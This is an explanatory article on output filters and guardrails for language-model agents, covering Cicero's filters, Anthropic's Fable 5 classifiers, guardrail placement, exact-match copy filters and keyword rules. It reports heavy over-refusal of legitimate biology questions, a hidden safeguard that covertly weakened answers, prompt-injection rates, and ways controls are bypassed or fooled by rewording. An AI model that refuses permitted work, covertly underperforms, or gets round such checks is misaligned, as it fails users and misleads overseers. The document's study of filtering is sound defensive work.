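# Output filtering for language-model agents: rules, classifiers and predicted effects

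## What an output filter does and where it sits

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, calling software tools and writing to people or other programs. An output filter sits between such an agent and its recipient, where it checks what the agent has written and then passes, blocks or replaces it. The usual term in product documentation is "guardrails", which also covers checks on the agent's input. What a filter should stop depends on the agent's job. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for agents, lists policy violations, harmful replies, disclosure of confidential information and claims to abilities the agent lacks.

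### From candidate to verdict

Researchers call the usual scheme "generate and filter". The agent writes one or more candidate messages without sending them. The filter gives each candidate a score, which can be the probability that the text is abusive, a predicted loss in money, or 1 if a forbidden word occurs and 0 if none does. The filter blocks any candidate that scores above a threshold. If a candidate passes, the system sends it. If none passes, the agent can try again, or the system uses a fallback, such as silence, a refusal or a weaker model's answer.

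Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses small separate classifiers to check both the requests to Claude Fable 5 and the model's outputs for restricted biology, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a classifier flags either one, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a weaker model that is less skilled in biology and so less useful to someone with bad intentions.

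A filter that only passes or blocks messages cannot improve them. If every candidate is poor, a stricter threshold leaves the agent with nothing to send, so the quality of its messages still depends on the model that writes them.

### What training and input screening leave over

Developers also reduce the number of bad messages by training the model itself to behave, which adds no separate check to each message. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment of the model as the main way to prevent misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI still monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, which it says takes significant compute.

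Developers add a second layer because training doesn't remove every error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. In these attacks, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read. About two in a thousand still succeeded, in a test that used attacks produced by OpenAI's own automated tester. OpenAI also tested Astra against attacks that try to talk the model out of its refusals. It ran those tests without Astra's production safeguards and noted that the results measure only one layer, since classifiers provide further protection in actual use.

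An external check also needs no retraining, according to *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system that intercepts agents' tool calls. The check catches mistakes that the trained model still makes, and it can outlast changes to the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of governing AI systems while they run and concluded that fine-tuning (further training by a later user) removes the controls inside a model, while controls that the hosting platform runs outside it can persist. Written instructions to the model are weaker than either kind of control. Microsoft observes that a system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, sits in the same stream as user input and possibly an attacker's text, so nothing enforces it.

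Input screening happens earlier and covers the user's request and any documents and tool results that an agent takes in. It can save computing by stopping a run before the agent's model starts. But some requests look harmless and lead to harmful results, which only a check on the result can find. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives this as the case for output checks and adds that they take more time and computing, because they must wait for the model's output and process more data. A builder may well want all three: training to make bad messages rare, input screening to turn away the obvious cases early, and an output filter to catch mistakes that appear only in what the agent writes.

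### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose an agent writes 100 messages, 10 of them bad, and a filter flags 17.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad messages | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable messages | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All messages | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of bad messages that the filter flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. The flag rate is the share of all messages that it flags, 17 of 100, or 17%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are bad, 8 of 17, or 47%, so more than half of the messages this filter blocks are acceptable.

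Precision depends heavily on how common bad messages are. If *b* is the share of bad messages, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

flag rate = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*), and precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If one message in a hundred is bad instead of one in ten, the same filter's precision drops from 47% to about 7.5%, even with the same recall and false positive rate. A filter that looked acceptable on a test set full of bad examples can therefore raise mostly false alarms in use.

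The four figures also differ in what it takes to measure them. Anyone can read the flag rate from a log. Precision requires a person to judge the flagged messages, and recall requires someone to search the messages that passed, where bad ones may be very rare. If an agent rewrites blocked messages and each new candidate is equally likely to pass, the agent needs on average 1 / (1 − flag rate) attempts per message, which is 1.2 at a flag rate of 17% and 2 at 50%.

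Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, or leaves one unchanged. Where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it deployed a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have cut fallbacks, but it would have missed more dangerous cases. The retrained classifier is better at separating dangerous queries from legitimate ones, and Anthropic checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content.

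### Three kinds of evidence

Filters differ most in what they base the score on. A rule-based filter applies fixed, hand-written tests, such as word lists and text patterns, so it looks only at the surface of the text. A learned content filter uses a model to judge what the text means, based on training examples or a written policy in the model's prompt. An outcome-based filter scores a message by what it predicts will happen if the agent sends it.

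An agent that buys parts for a manufacturer might write to a supplier, "My client's production line stops on 14 March, so we need the parts by then."

A rule that blocks the client's deadline in any date format catches this message. It would miss "the line stops two weeks from Friday", and it would block "I will reply by 14 March", which doesn't reveal the deadline.

A learned content filter with the policy "do not reveal the client's negotiating position" should flag both versions of the disclosure and let the harmless reply through. It cannot determine whether the disclosure would do harm, because that depends on the supplier. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives a sharper example of this gap, in which Llama Guard, a family of small open models for moderating text, may classify a command that erases a whole disk by the words around it rather than by the fact that the command cannot be undone.

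An outcome-based filter would compare the forecast if a message is sent with the forecast if it is not. Suppose that without the message there is a 30% chance that the parts come late, at a cost of $50,000, and that the message would cut the chance to 5% but lead the supplier to add $8,000 to the price. Sending it lowers the expected cost from $15,000 to $10,500, so the filter passes a message that the other two would block. If the supplier would add $20,000 instead, the expected cost rises to $22,500 and the filter blocks the message. The decision depends on the forecast and on what the builder has put into the score. A client who simply wants the date kept secret gets no protection unless the score includes a penalty for revealing it.

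### Cicero

Cicero, an agent that Meta's AI researchers built in 2022, used all three kinds of filter, with published measurements for each. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight for control of a map of Europe. A player wins outright by taking 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their moves simultaneously. Units of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs another player's support to advance, but promises aren't binding. Messages can win allies, but they can also reveal to an enemy where a player plans to attack.

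*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent with one part for planning and another for writing messages. The planning part predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and picks Cicero's move. From this it derives an "intent", which is a set of planned actions for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. A dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained on messages from 40,408 human games, then writes candidate messages to fit the intent. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's help, the model might write a message asking that neighbour to support the move.

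Steering the model in this way removed many errors before any filter ran. Diplomacy experts who rated messages in 126 game situations found 87% of the steered model's messages consistent with the state of the game and 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 62% and 76% for a model that saw only the conversation. But about one message in eight still contradicted the state of the game, and Cicero sent more than a hundred messages a game. A series of filters therefore checked the candidate messages: word lists and other fixed rules, an ensemble of 16 classifiers that detected nonsense, a test of whether the message fitted the intent, and a value-based filter that estimated how the recipient would react.

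The intent test is a real example of the arithmetic above. The team calibrated it on 1,013 messages, 20 of which annotators had marked as contradicting the intent. The test caught 13 of those (65%) but also flagged about 240 of the others (about 24%), so its precision was about 5%. This was acceptable for Cicero because a blocked message usually meant only that it had to generate another. If a company sent every flagged message to a human reviewer, about 19 in 20 would be false alarms.

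Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know at the time that one of their opponents was a machine. Its mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for the others. The seven players in a game share 100%, so the average score is 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. These scores measure the whole agent, including its planner, so they don't show how much the filters contributed. The filters did let some mistakes through. In one example from Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the agent, playing Austria, contradicts its own earlier request that Italy move to Venice. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the five-minute negotiation periods helped such mistakes go unnoticed.

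Cicero is old, and its dialogue model is tiny by current standards. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses a model of about 30 billion parameters just for checking. But Cicero's filters are still worth studying, because their designers measured them separately and because a game's score gives "this message would do harm" a definite meaning.

### Filters in the agent products of 2026

In a chat product, the obvious place for the filter is just before the reply reaches the user. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) puts its guardrail there. A proxy collects the agent's tool calls, observations and reasoning into one record, the guardrail model checks it, and the system releases or blocks the reply. *Persona Guardrail* runs its last check at the same point, using one list of what the agent's responses should look like and another of what they must not contain. That check may stop a bad reply even after an attack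 has influenced the agent.

However, an agent sends many of its messages through tools rather than as replies. The buying agent e-mails the supplier through a tool, and its final reply may only tell the client that the e-mail was sent. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for rules on agents, covers such messages by defining eight points, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown, at which a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. Its worked example is an e-mail agent that must not write to outsiders. The policy checks the recipient's address, which is an argument of the tool call, before the call runs.

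OpenAI warns in its developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, that in a chain of cooperating agents, output guardrails run only on the agent that produces the final output. They don't check a message that a subordinate agent sends through a tool. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect, and pausing sensitive actions until a person or a policy approves them.

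Microsoft's Foundry platform can scan content at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview, and a builder can lose them without noticing, because a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. If the new one has no control for tool calls, the content of those calls goes out unscanned. Foundry's "low" threshold setting flags harmful content of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest of the three active levels, but the documentation labels it the least restrictive.

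No single placement lets a filter check everything an agent does. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. By its analysis, five of the paths bypass every arrangement except monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One is a background process that keeps running after the original command has been checked. Kernel monitoring observes nearly everything the agent's processes do, but it doesn't record message content. A filter at that level could detect that the buying agent had contacted the supplier, but it would have no text to judge.

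## Deciding what to block

A filter cannot apply an aim such as "no dangerous biology" or "no nonsense" until someone has decided which messages fall under it. Two people checking Diplomacy messages for nonsense would agree about gibberish, but they might disagree about a message that proposes a legal but pointless move. A usable policy for Cicero might block messages that contradict the board or Cicero's own earlier messages, and explicitly allow threats and poor suggestions, which are ordinary parts of the game. The builder needs to settle such cases in writing because people will later use the policy to label examples and count the filter's mistakes.

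### A list of what to block and a list of what to allow

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic writes such a policy, which the paper calls a constitution. The constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that describe restricted and permitted content. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and the classifier learns from them.

The published constitution concerns chemical weapons, and its restricted list is short and specific. It covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising Schedule 1 chemicals, a group defined by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and getting around the controls on buying them. Because the list names both the substances and the kinds of work, a reader can decide most cases from the list alone.

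The permitted list is much longer, and it includes some surprising entries.

| Permitted group | Examples | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | School chemistry, the chemistry of cooking, very basic information about chemical weapons | Stops the classifier from treating all chemistry as suspicious |
| Harm outside chemistry | Hacking, counterfeiting money | Leaves other kinds of harm to other safeguards |
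| Harmless text on other subjects | Film reviews, purifying natural gas, "release systems for a computer program" | Shows that words from the restricted list also occur in innocent text |

Listing permitted content reduces over-blocking because it keeps a classifier from relying on topic alone. Suppose all the harmful training examples concern chemistry and all the harmless ones come from everyday chat. A classifier could separate the two sets just by detecting chemistry, and would then block a pupil's chemistry homework. If the harmless set also contains chemistry, the classifier has to learn what distinguishes homework from weapons work.

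Sharma and colleagues tested this by training classifiers with and without the examples generated from the permitted list. Both versions also trained on a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. With the false positive rate held to a fixed limit, the extra examples improved robustness by more than 40%, so the classifiers caught more attacks. A builder could raise the threshold to trade some of that gain for fewer false alarms. Leaving out any one of the three groups made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. In early experiments, the team also reduced false positives by finding topics that a classifier wrongly refused, adding them to the permitted list and retraining.

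The team's prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, while a later system raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The permitted list can't account for all of the difference, because the team also changed the thresholds and the training data, and narrowed the subject from several kinds of weapons to chemical weapons alone. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

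The remaining errors were concentrated among difficult questions close to the restricted subject. The later system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A filter with a low average error rate can therefore still wrongly flag many of the questions chemists ask.

### Doubtful cases

The same two lists would work for the agent that buys parts for a manufacturer. The restricted list could contain the client's deadline, its highest acceptable price and its other suppliers' quotes, however the agent phrases them. The permitted list could contain the delivery address, the date by which the agent will reply, and any deadline the client has agreed to disclose. But "we would like to settle this soon" fits neither list, because it suggests urgency without giving a date.

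The policy needs a default for unclear cases. Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifier to flag a conversation that is too garbled to understand, but not to flag an innocent one merely because it could conceivably hide something.

A builder can choose a default by comparing costs. Let *p* be the share of messages in a doubtful category that would do harm, *H* the average harm from sending one of those, and *L* the average loss from blocking an acceptable one. Blocking the whole category is cheaper when

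*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*).

If a hint of urgency leads the supplier to add $8,000 to the price, and blocking a harmless message costs $400 in delay, the agent should block the category when more than about 5% of the messages in it would raise the price that much. If the possible harm is a biological weapon, even a tiny share of harmful requests can justify blocking. A fallback that still gives the user a useful answer lowers *L*, which reduces the loss from a wide safety margin.

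### What a threshold can adjust

Cloud platforms let customers start filtering sooner. Microsoft's Foundry, for example, supplies ready-made checks with a choice of severity levels, so customers don't have to write a constitution or collect examples. But the severity level changes only how much of a category gets through. A filter for violent content won't catch a disclosed deadline at any setting, because the deadline is outside its category. And if a classifier gives a nurse's question about overdoses the same score as a poisoner's, no threshold can separate them.

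Sharma and colleagues defined harmful content in the constitution, then searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within set limits on false positives. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal.

### Fable 5 launches with most biology blocked

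Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it widened the restrictions because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

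Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic therefore redirected most requests about biology and chemistry, and said it would narrow the block later.

Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate was far higher for people who worked in the blocked fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

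Users complained about much simpler requests. A press report, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quoted the immunologist Derya Unutmaz as saying that the classifiers flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user could not get help editing a security architect's résumé. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions partway through a task. These anecdotes do not provide an error rate, but they fit the Vals AI result, which meant that a biologist who chose Fable 5 was mostly using Opus 4.8.

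### The invisible safeguard

Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping other companies build frontier language models. It covered work such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Anthropic feared that its model would speed up developers whose systems posed similar risks but lacked comparable safeguards.

At first, Anthropic hid this safeguard from users. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic explained that Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of handing them to another model. The system would deliberately weaken the answers by altering the prompt or using steering vectors, which change a model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

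Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers reacted angrily. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's.

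Anthropic announced a reversal the day after the launch and revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as they did in biology. The company explained both decisions in a passage reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. With a hidden safeguard, it could target requests more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should know which safeguards apply to them and why. It also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

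Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to probe, since someone who sees every block can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. But it also leaves wrongly flagged users worse off. They cannot appeal or switch to another model, and they may publish results without knowing that the system weakened the answers. Everyone else has reason to distrust a poor answer, because nobody can tell which requests the safeguard affects. The company also loses the error reports it needs to improve the classifier.

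Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the company now charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before any answer appears. This is another way to discourage probing, because it makes repeated attempts more expensive, but it also bills honest users for some refusals. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories.

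Willison welcomed the visible notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on frontier development altogether. Improving the notices would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the policy itself.

### The August rewrite

Anthropic interrupted the rollout on 12 June, suspending access to the model because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored access, and it released the retrained biology classifier in August.

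Anthropic first spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions. Anthropic kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

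Anthropic first presented the 85% drop as covering biology-related fallbacks in general. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, described the result more narrowly, saying that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under that description, the figure is weak evidence of how often the classifier blocks working scientists.

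Neither description shows how many harmful requests get through. If 1,000 fallbacks drop to 150, the 850 requests that now pass could all be harmless, or a few could be dangerous. Anthropic gave no recall for the new classifier. The 85% figure also doesn't measure the effect of output filtering alone, because the Fable classifiers screen requests too. They also check the files and search results the model reads, so a user can be blocked because of text someone else wrote.

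The new constitution still restricts virology, toxicology and molecular design because Anthropic considers them dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. A vaccine researcher whose question goes to Opus 5 may call this a false positive, but under Anthropic's policy the classifier has worked correctly. More training cannot resolve this conflict, since a weapons developer may ask the same question.

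Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program checks who is asking and gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with safeguards designed for research work. When Anthropic launched the two models, it had enrolled the first participants and planned to expand the program.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also changed its cybersecurity policy. Users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity safeguards and attributed part of the fall to this new permission, so some of the improvement came from redefining what counts as a mistake. Anyone comparing two versions of a filter should score both against the same policy, to separate the effect of a better classifier from that of a more permissive rule.

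Fable 5.2, the most recent version, still redirects a large share of dual-use biology questions, and Anthropic advises against using the Fable models for professional biology or drug development.

### Whether to start broad

Anthropic argues that waiting for a precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Starting with a broad block let programmers and office workers use the model at once, while the wide margin protected against misuse that Anthropic could not yet recognise precisely.

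The broad block mostly harmed people in biology and medicine. They waited about two months for Fable 5 to answer ordinary questions reliably, and professional researchers still need special access. The block also reduced goodwill, because users who see a filter stop harmless questions have less reason to believe the company when it says a particular restriction is necessary.

Starting with a broad filter was defensible for biology because the worst outcome was irreversible, most users rarely asked about the subject, and Opus 4.8 could still answer many of the blocked questions. Most of these reasons don't apply to a filter on the buying agent's e-mails. A bad message does limited harm, nearly every message concerns the sensitive subject, and a block with no substitute message could stop the client's production line. The filter's builder would do better to start with a short restricted list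 and add to it as mistakes appear.

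## Filtering by fixed rules

A builder can turn some parts of a written policy directly into code. The buying agent's restricted list includes the client's deadline and highest acceptable price, which are a date and a number. A short program can search each outgoing message for both in a fraction of a millisecond, without machine learning.

### The main kinds of rule

The simplest rule checks each message against a list of banned words and phrases. The builder has to choose between matching whole words and matching any run of letters. A list that bans "ass" as a run of letters also blocks "class" and "passage", while whole-word matching misses unlisted plurals and compounds.

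A regular expression is a pattern that describes many strings at once. This one searches for the client's deadline:

`\b14(th)?\s+March\b`

Here `\b` marks the edge of a word, `(th)?` allows an optional "th", and `\s+` stands for one or more spaces. If the program ignores capital letters, the pattern gives these results:

| Message | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "We need the parts by 14 March." | Blocked | Yes |
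| "The line stops on 14th march." | Blocked | Yes |
| "We need the parts by March 14." | Passed | No |
| "The line stops two weeks from Friday." | Passed | No |
| "I will reply by 14 March." | Blocked | No |
| "Please deliver to 14 March Road." | Blocked | No |

More patterns would catch "March 14" and "14/3". A date parser would be tidier, because it converts every written date to one standard form before the comparison. But a filter using a typical parser would still raise both false alarms in the table, because the parser would find the date 14 March in each message.

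An exact-match check compares a message, or a long stretch of it, with stored text. It suits material that the builder already has, such as a confidential document or the agent's earlier messages.

Detectors for personal data add further tests to the patterns. To find a payment card number, a detector can look for 16 digits and then apply the checksum that card companies build into their numbers. The checksum doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be divisible by 10. A random number passes one time in ten, so the checksum removes about 90% of the false alarms from sources such as order numbers. Names have no fixed form, so detectors usually need a learned model to recognise them. Toyoda and colleagues name Presidio as a current tool for finding and removing sensitive content in the data that agents send to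 their tools.

An allowlist blocks everything except what someone has listed. The buying agent might be allowed to send links to only two websites, or to place orders only through a form with fields for part number, quantity and address. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) applies allowlists to systems of several agents. In its example, one agent queries a database and another e-mails a summary. A fixed rule can stop the database agent from contacting the e-mail service directly, whatever the message contains, and can reject a message in an undeclared format. The design uses code to check requirements wherever possible and leaves judgements about meaning to a language model.

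Agents that write software need code scanners, which search a program for dangerous patterns, such as a password written into the code or a database query assembled from raw user input. LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source security tools for agents, includes one. Scanners find only the patterns that someone has described, but many analyse the code's structure as well as its text, so renaming a variable or changing the spacing doesn't necessarily hide a problem.

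### Cicero's rules

In the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) list the fixed rules that ran alongside Cicero's classifiers. One set blocked offensive language. The team began with a public list of obscene words, then searched the roughly 12 million messages in its training data for common hostile phrases. Some of these were specific to Diplomacy or to online games, so a general list might have missed them. Finally, the team gave the dialogue model an aggressive message followed by an opening such as "He's such a...", and added common insults from the completions to the list.

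Brown and colleagues concluded that ready-made toxicity classifiers, which would have saved this work, would be unsuitable for Diplomacy. Talk of attacking or stabbing someone is a warning sign in most online conversation, but in Diplomacy "Let's attack France" is an ordinary proposal and "Why did you stab me?" is a complaint about a broken promise. A filter that flagged such messages would block much of the negotiation. A word list can leave out "attack" and "stab" and still ban the insults.

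The offensive-language rules fired on 3 of about 1,300 raw messages, or 0.2%. (A table in the same supplement gives 4 of 1,330.) Cicero sent an average of 128 messages a game, so without these rules it might have sent one such message every three or four games. That is often enough to matter, because an insult can lose Cicero an ally. The count excludes any offensive messages the rules missed, and Brown and colleagues say only that the filters prevented most, but not all, bad behaviour in games with people.

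The other rules had little to do with offence. The team counted how often each one fired on 1,330 raw messages from Cicero's first 15 official games:

| Rule | What it blocked | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | A message under 20 characters, if it was the first to that player in the turn or came straight after another short one | 133 | 10.0% |
| Repeats | An exact copy of a message already sent that turn | 51 | 3.8% |
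| Formatting and privacy | Links, e-mail addresses, common names, imitations of the website's automatic notices | 14 | 1.1% |
| Ungrounded topics | About 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", "previous game" and "internet" | 10 | 0.8% |

The rules, including those against offensive language, blocked 15.5% of the messages, mostly for being dull. Brown and colleagues had found that one short, dull message tended to lead to more, and that repetition in the training data made the model repeat itself. Both of these rules depend on what Cicero has already sent. A fixed rule can therefore take some account of the conversation if the builder stores the relevant facts.

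The list of ungrounded topics targeted invented statements. Human players often chat about their personal lives, earlier games and problems with the website, and the model imitated this chat without having any information on these subjects. The team collected phrases for the list from games that Cicero had played against itself. Banning "timezone" did almost no harm to Cicero, which had no information about time zones, but the same ban would seriously impair an agent that books flights.

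The ban on names and addresses was a second safeguard. The website that supplied the training games had already removed personal data with a program, which missed nothing in 100 games that people also redacted by hand. That test measured only recall, so the program may also have removed harmless text.

Some of these rules were crude. The short-message rule, for example, would block a sensible reply like "Yes, agreed" if Cicero's previous message to that player was also short. The model could then satisfy the rule just by writing something longer.

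### Filters against copied text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including personal information and copyrighted work. Because the developer has the original text, a filter can check the model's output for exact matches. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot offered a filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter to test how much protection exact matching can give.

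The filter checks each token (a word or part of a word) before the model adds it. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence that appears in the training data, the model must choose a different one. Checking only finished answers is less reliable, because a model that has memorised a passage well may reproduce it at every attempt, so that no answer passes the check.

The program can't search 800 gigabytes of text for every token, so it uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which sequences it has stored. The record is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. To store a sequence, the program uses several hash functions to convert it into positions in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To check a new sequence, it computes the positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the program never stored that sequence. If all of them are 1, it probably did, although other sequences may have set the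 same bits. With *m* bits, *k* hash functions and *s* stored sequences, the chance of a false match is about

(1 − e^(−*ks*/*m*))^*k*.

A Bloom filter with ten bits per sequence and seven hash functions gives a false match about 0.8% of the time. In a 300-token answer, this would cause two or three needless changes of wording. That rate is tolerable when the filter replaces single tokens, but a filter that discarded the whole answer at each match would need a much lower one.

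Ippolito and colleagues reduced the record from 40.5 to 1.6 gigabytes by storing only sequences that occur more than once in the training data, since models are most likely to memorise those. They also had to choose a sequence length, because short sequences would block common phrases and long ones would let more copied text through.

The filter blocked exact copies of the stored sequences, but the models still produced near-copies. One different token in every ten is enough to pass the filter. The models misspelled words, changed the spacing or wrote "&" for "and" without being asked. Copilot's filter had the same weakness. When Ippolito and colleagues gave Copilot a prompt with French variable names, it reproduced a well-known function from the game Quake with the names translated. A French programmer could get the same result without trying to evade the filter.

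To estimate the scale of the problem, the team scored the overlap between each output and the original text from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.75 as a copy. By this measure, unfiltered models produced up to twice as many copies as exact matching had found. The team warns that this rough cutoff may count too many cases or too few. But the examples alone show that a developer who relies on an exact-match filter cannot promise privacy, and can make only the much weaker promise that a stored passage will not appear word for word.

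Plagiarism detectors partly solve this problem because they also search for reworded passages. But looser matching causes more false alarms, especially in code, where two programmers may independently write nearly the same lines.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message and ended the chat when it tried to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names caused no error for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, so the block was in the ChatGPT product rather than in the model. The block also depended on the exact spelling. The science news site IFLScience found that ChatGPT would write "David Meyer".

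Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first person on the list. He threatened to sue for defamation in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, a law professor, who told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him.

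The reasons for blocking the other names are less clear. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* connects the block on Scorza's name to a request that OpenAI delete his data, but offers only a guess about Faber. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company removed that block. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, reported on 4 December that other names were still blocked.

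OpenAI had good reason to prevent false accusations against Hood. But searching for a name cannot establish whether a statement is true, so the rule blocked everything containing the name. As Ars Technica pointed out, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Anyone could also interrupt other people's sessions by putting a listed name on a web page that ChatGPT might read. The rule would not have caught an accusation that identified Hood by his office instead of his name.

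A narrower rule could block the name only near words such as "bribery" or "prison". That would help the teacher, but it would also block the true account of Hood's role, which involves bribery too. A filter has to judge what the sentence claims about Hood to separate the true account from the false one.

### Keyword lists in China's national standard

China has included keyword lists in a national standard for services that offer AI-generated content to the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the provider updates at least weekly. The library should contain at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and public-order risks, such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and at least 100 for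 each of nine kinds of discrimination. The category minimums add up to 2,500, so providers can choose how to distribute most of the list.

The figures have limited binding force because they are in an appendix marked "for reference", and a catalogue entry for *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, another English title of the same standard, classes it as recommended. In the February 2024 forerunner, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the keyword library was a numbered item in the main text. The main text of the current standard still tells providers to check users' input with "keywords, classification models, and other means". For models that run on a user's own device, it tells them to review the model's output with technologies such as keyword libraries. Officials can use the standard when they register and test services,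 so providers have reason to follow even the appendix.

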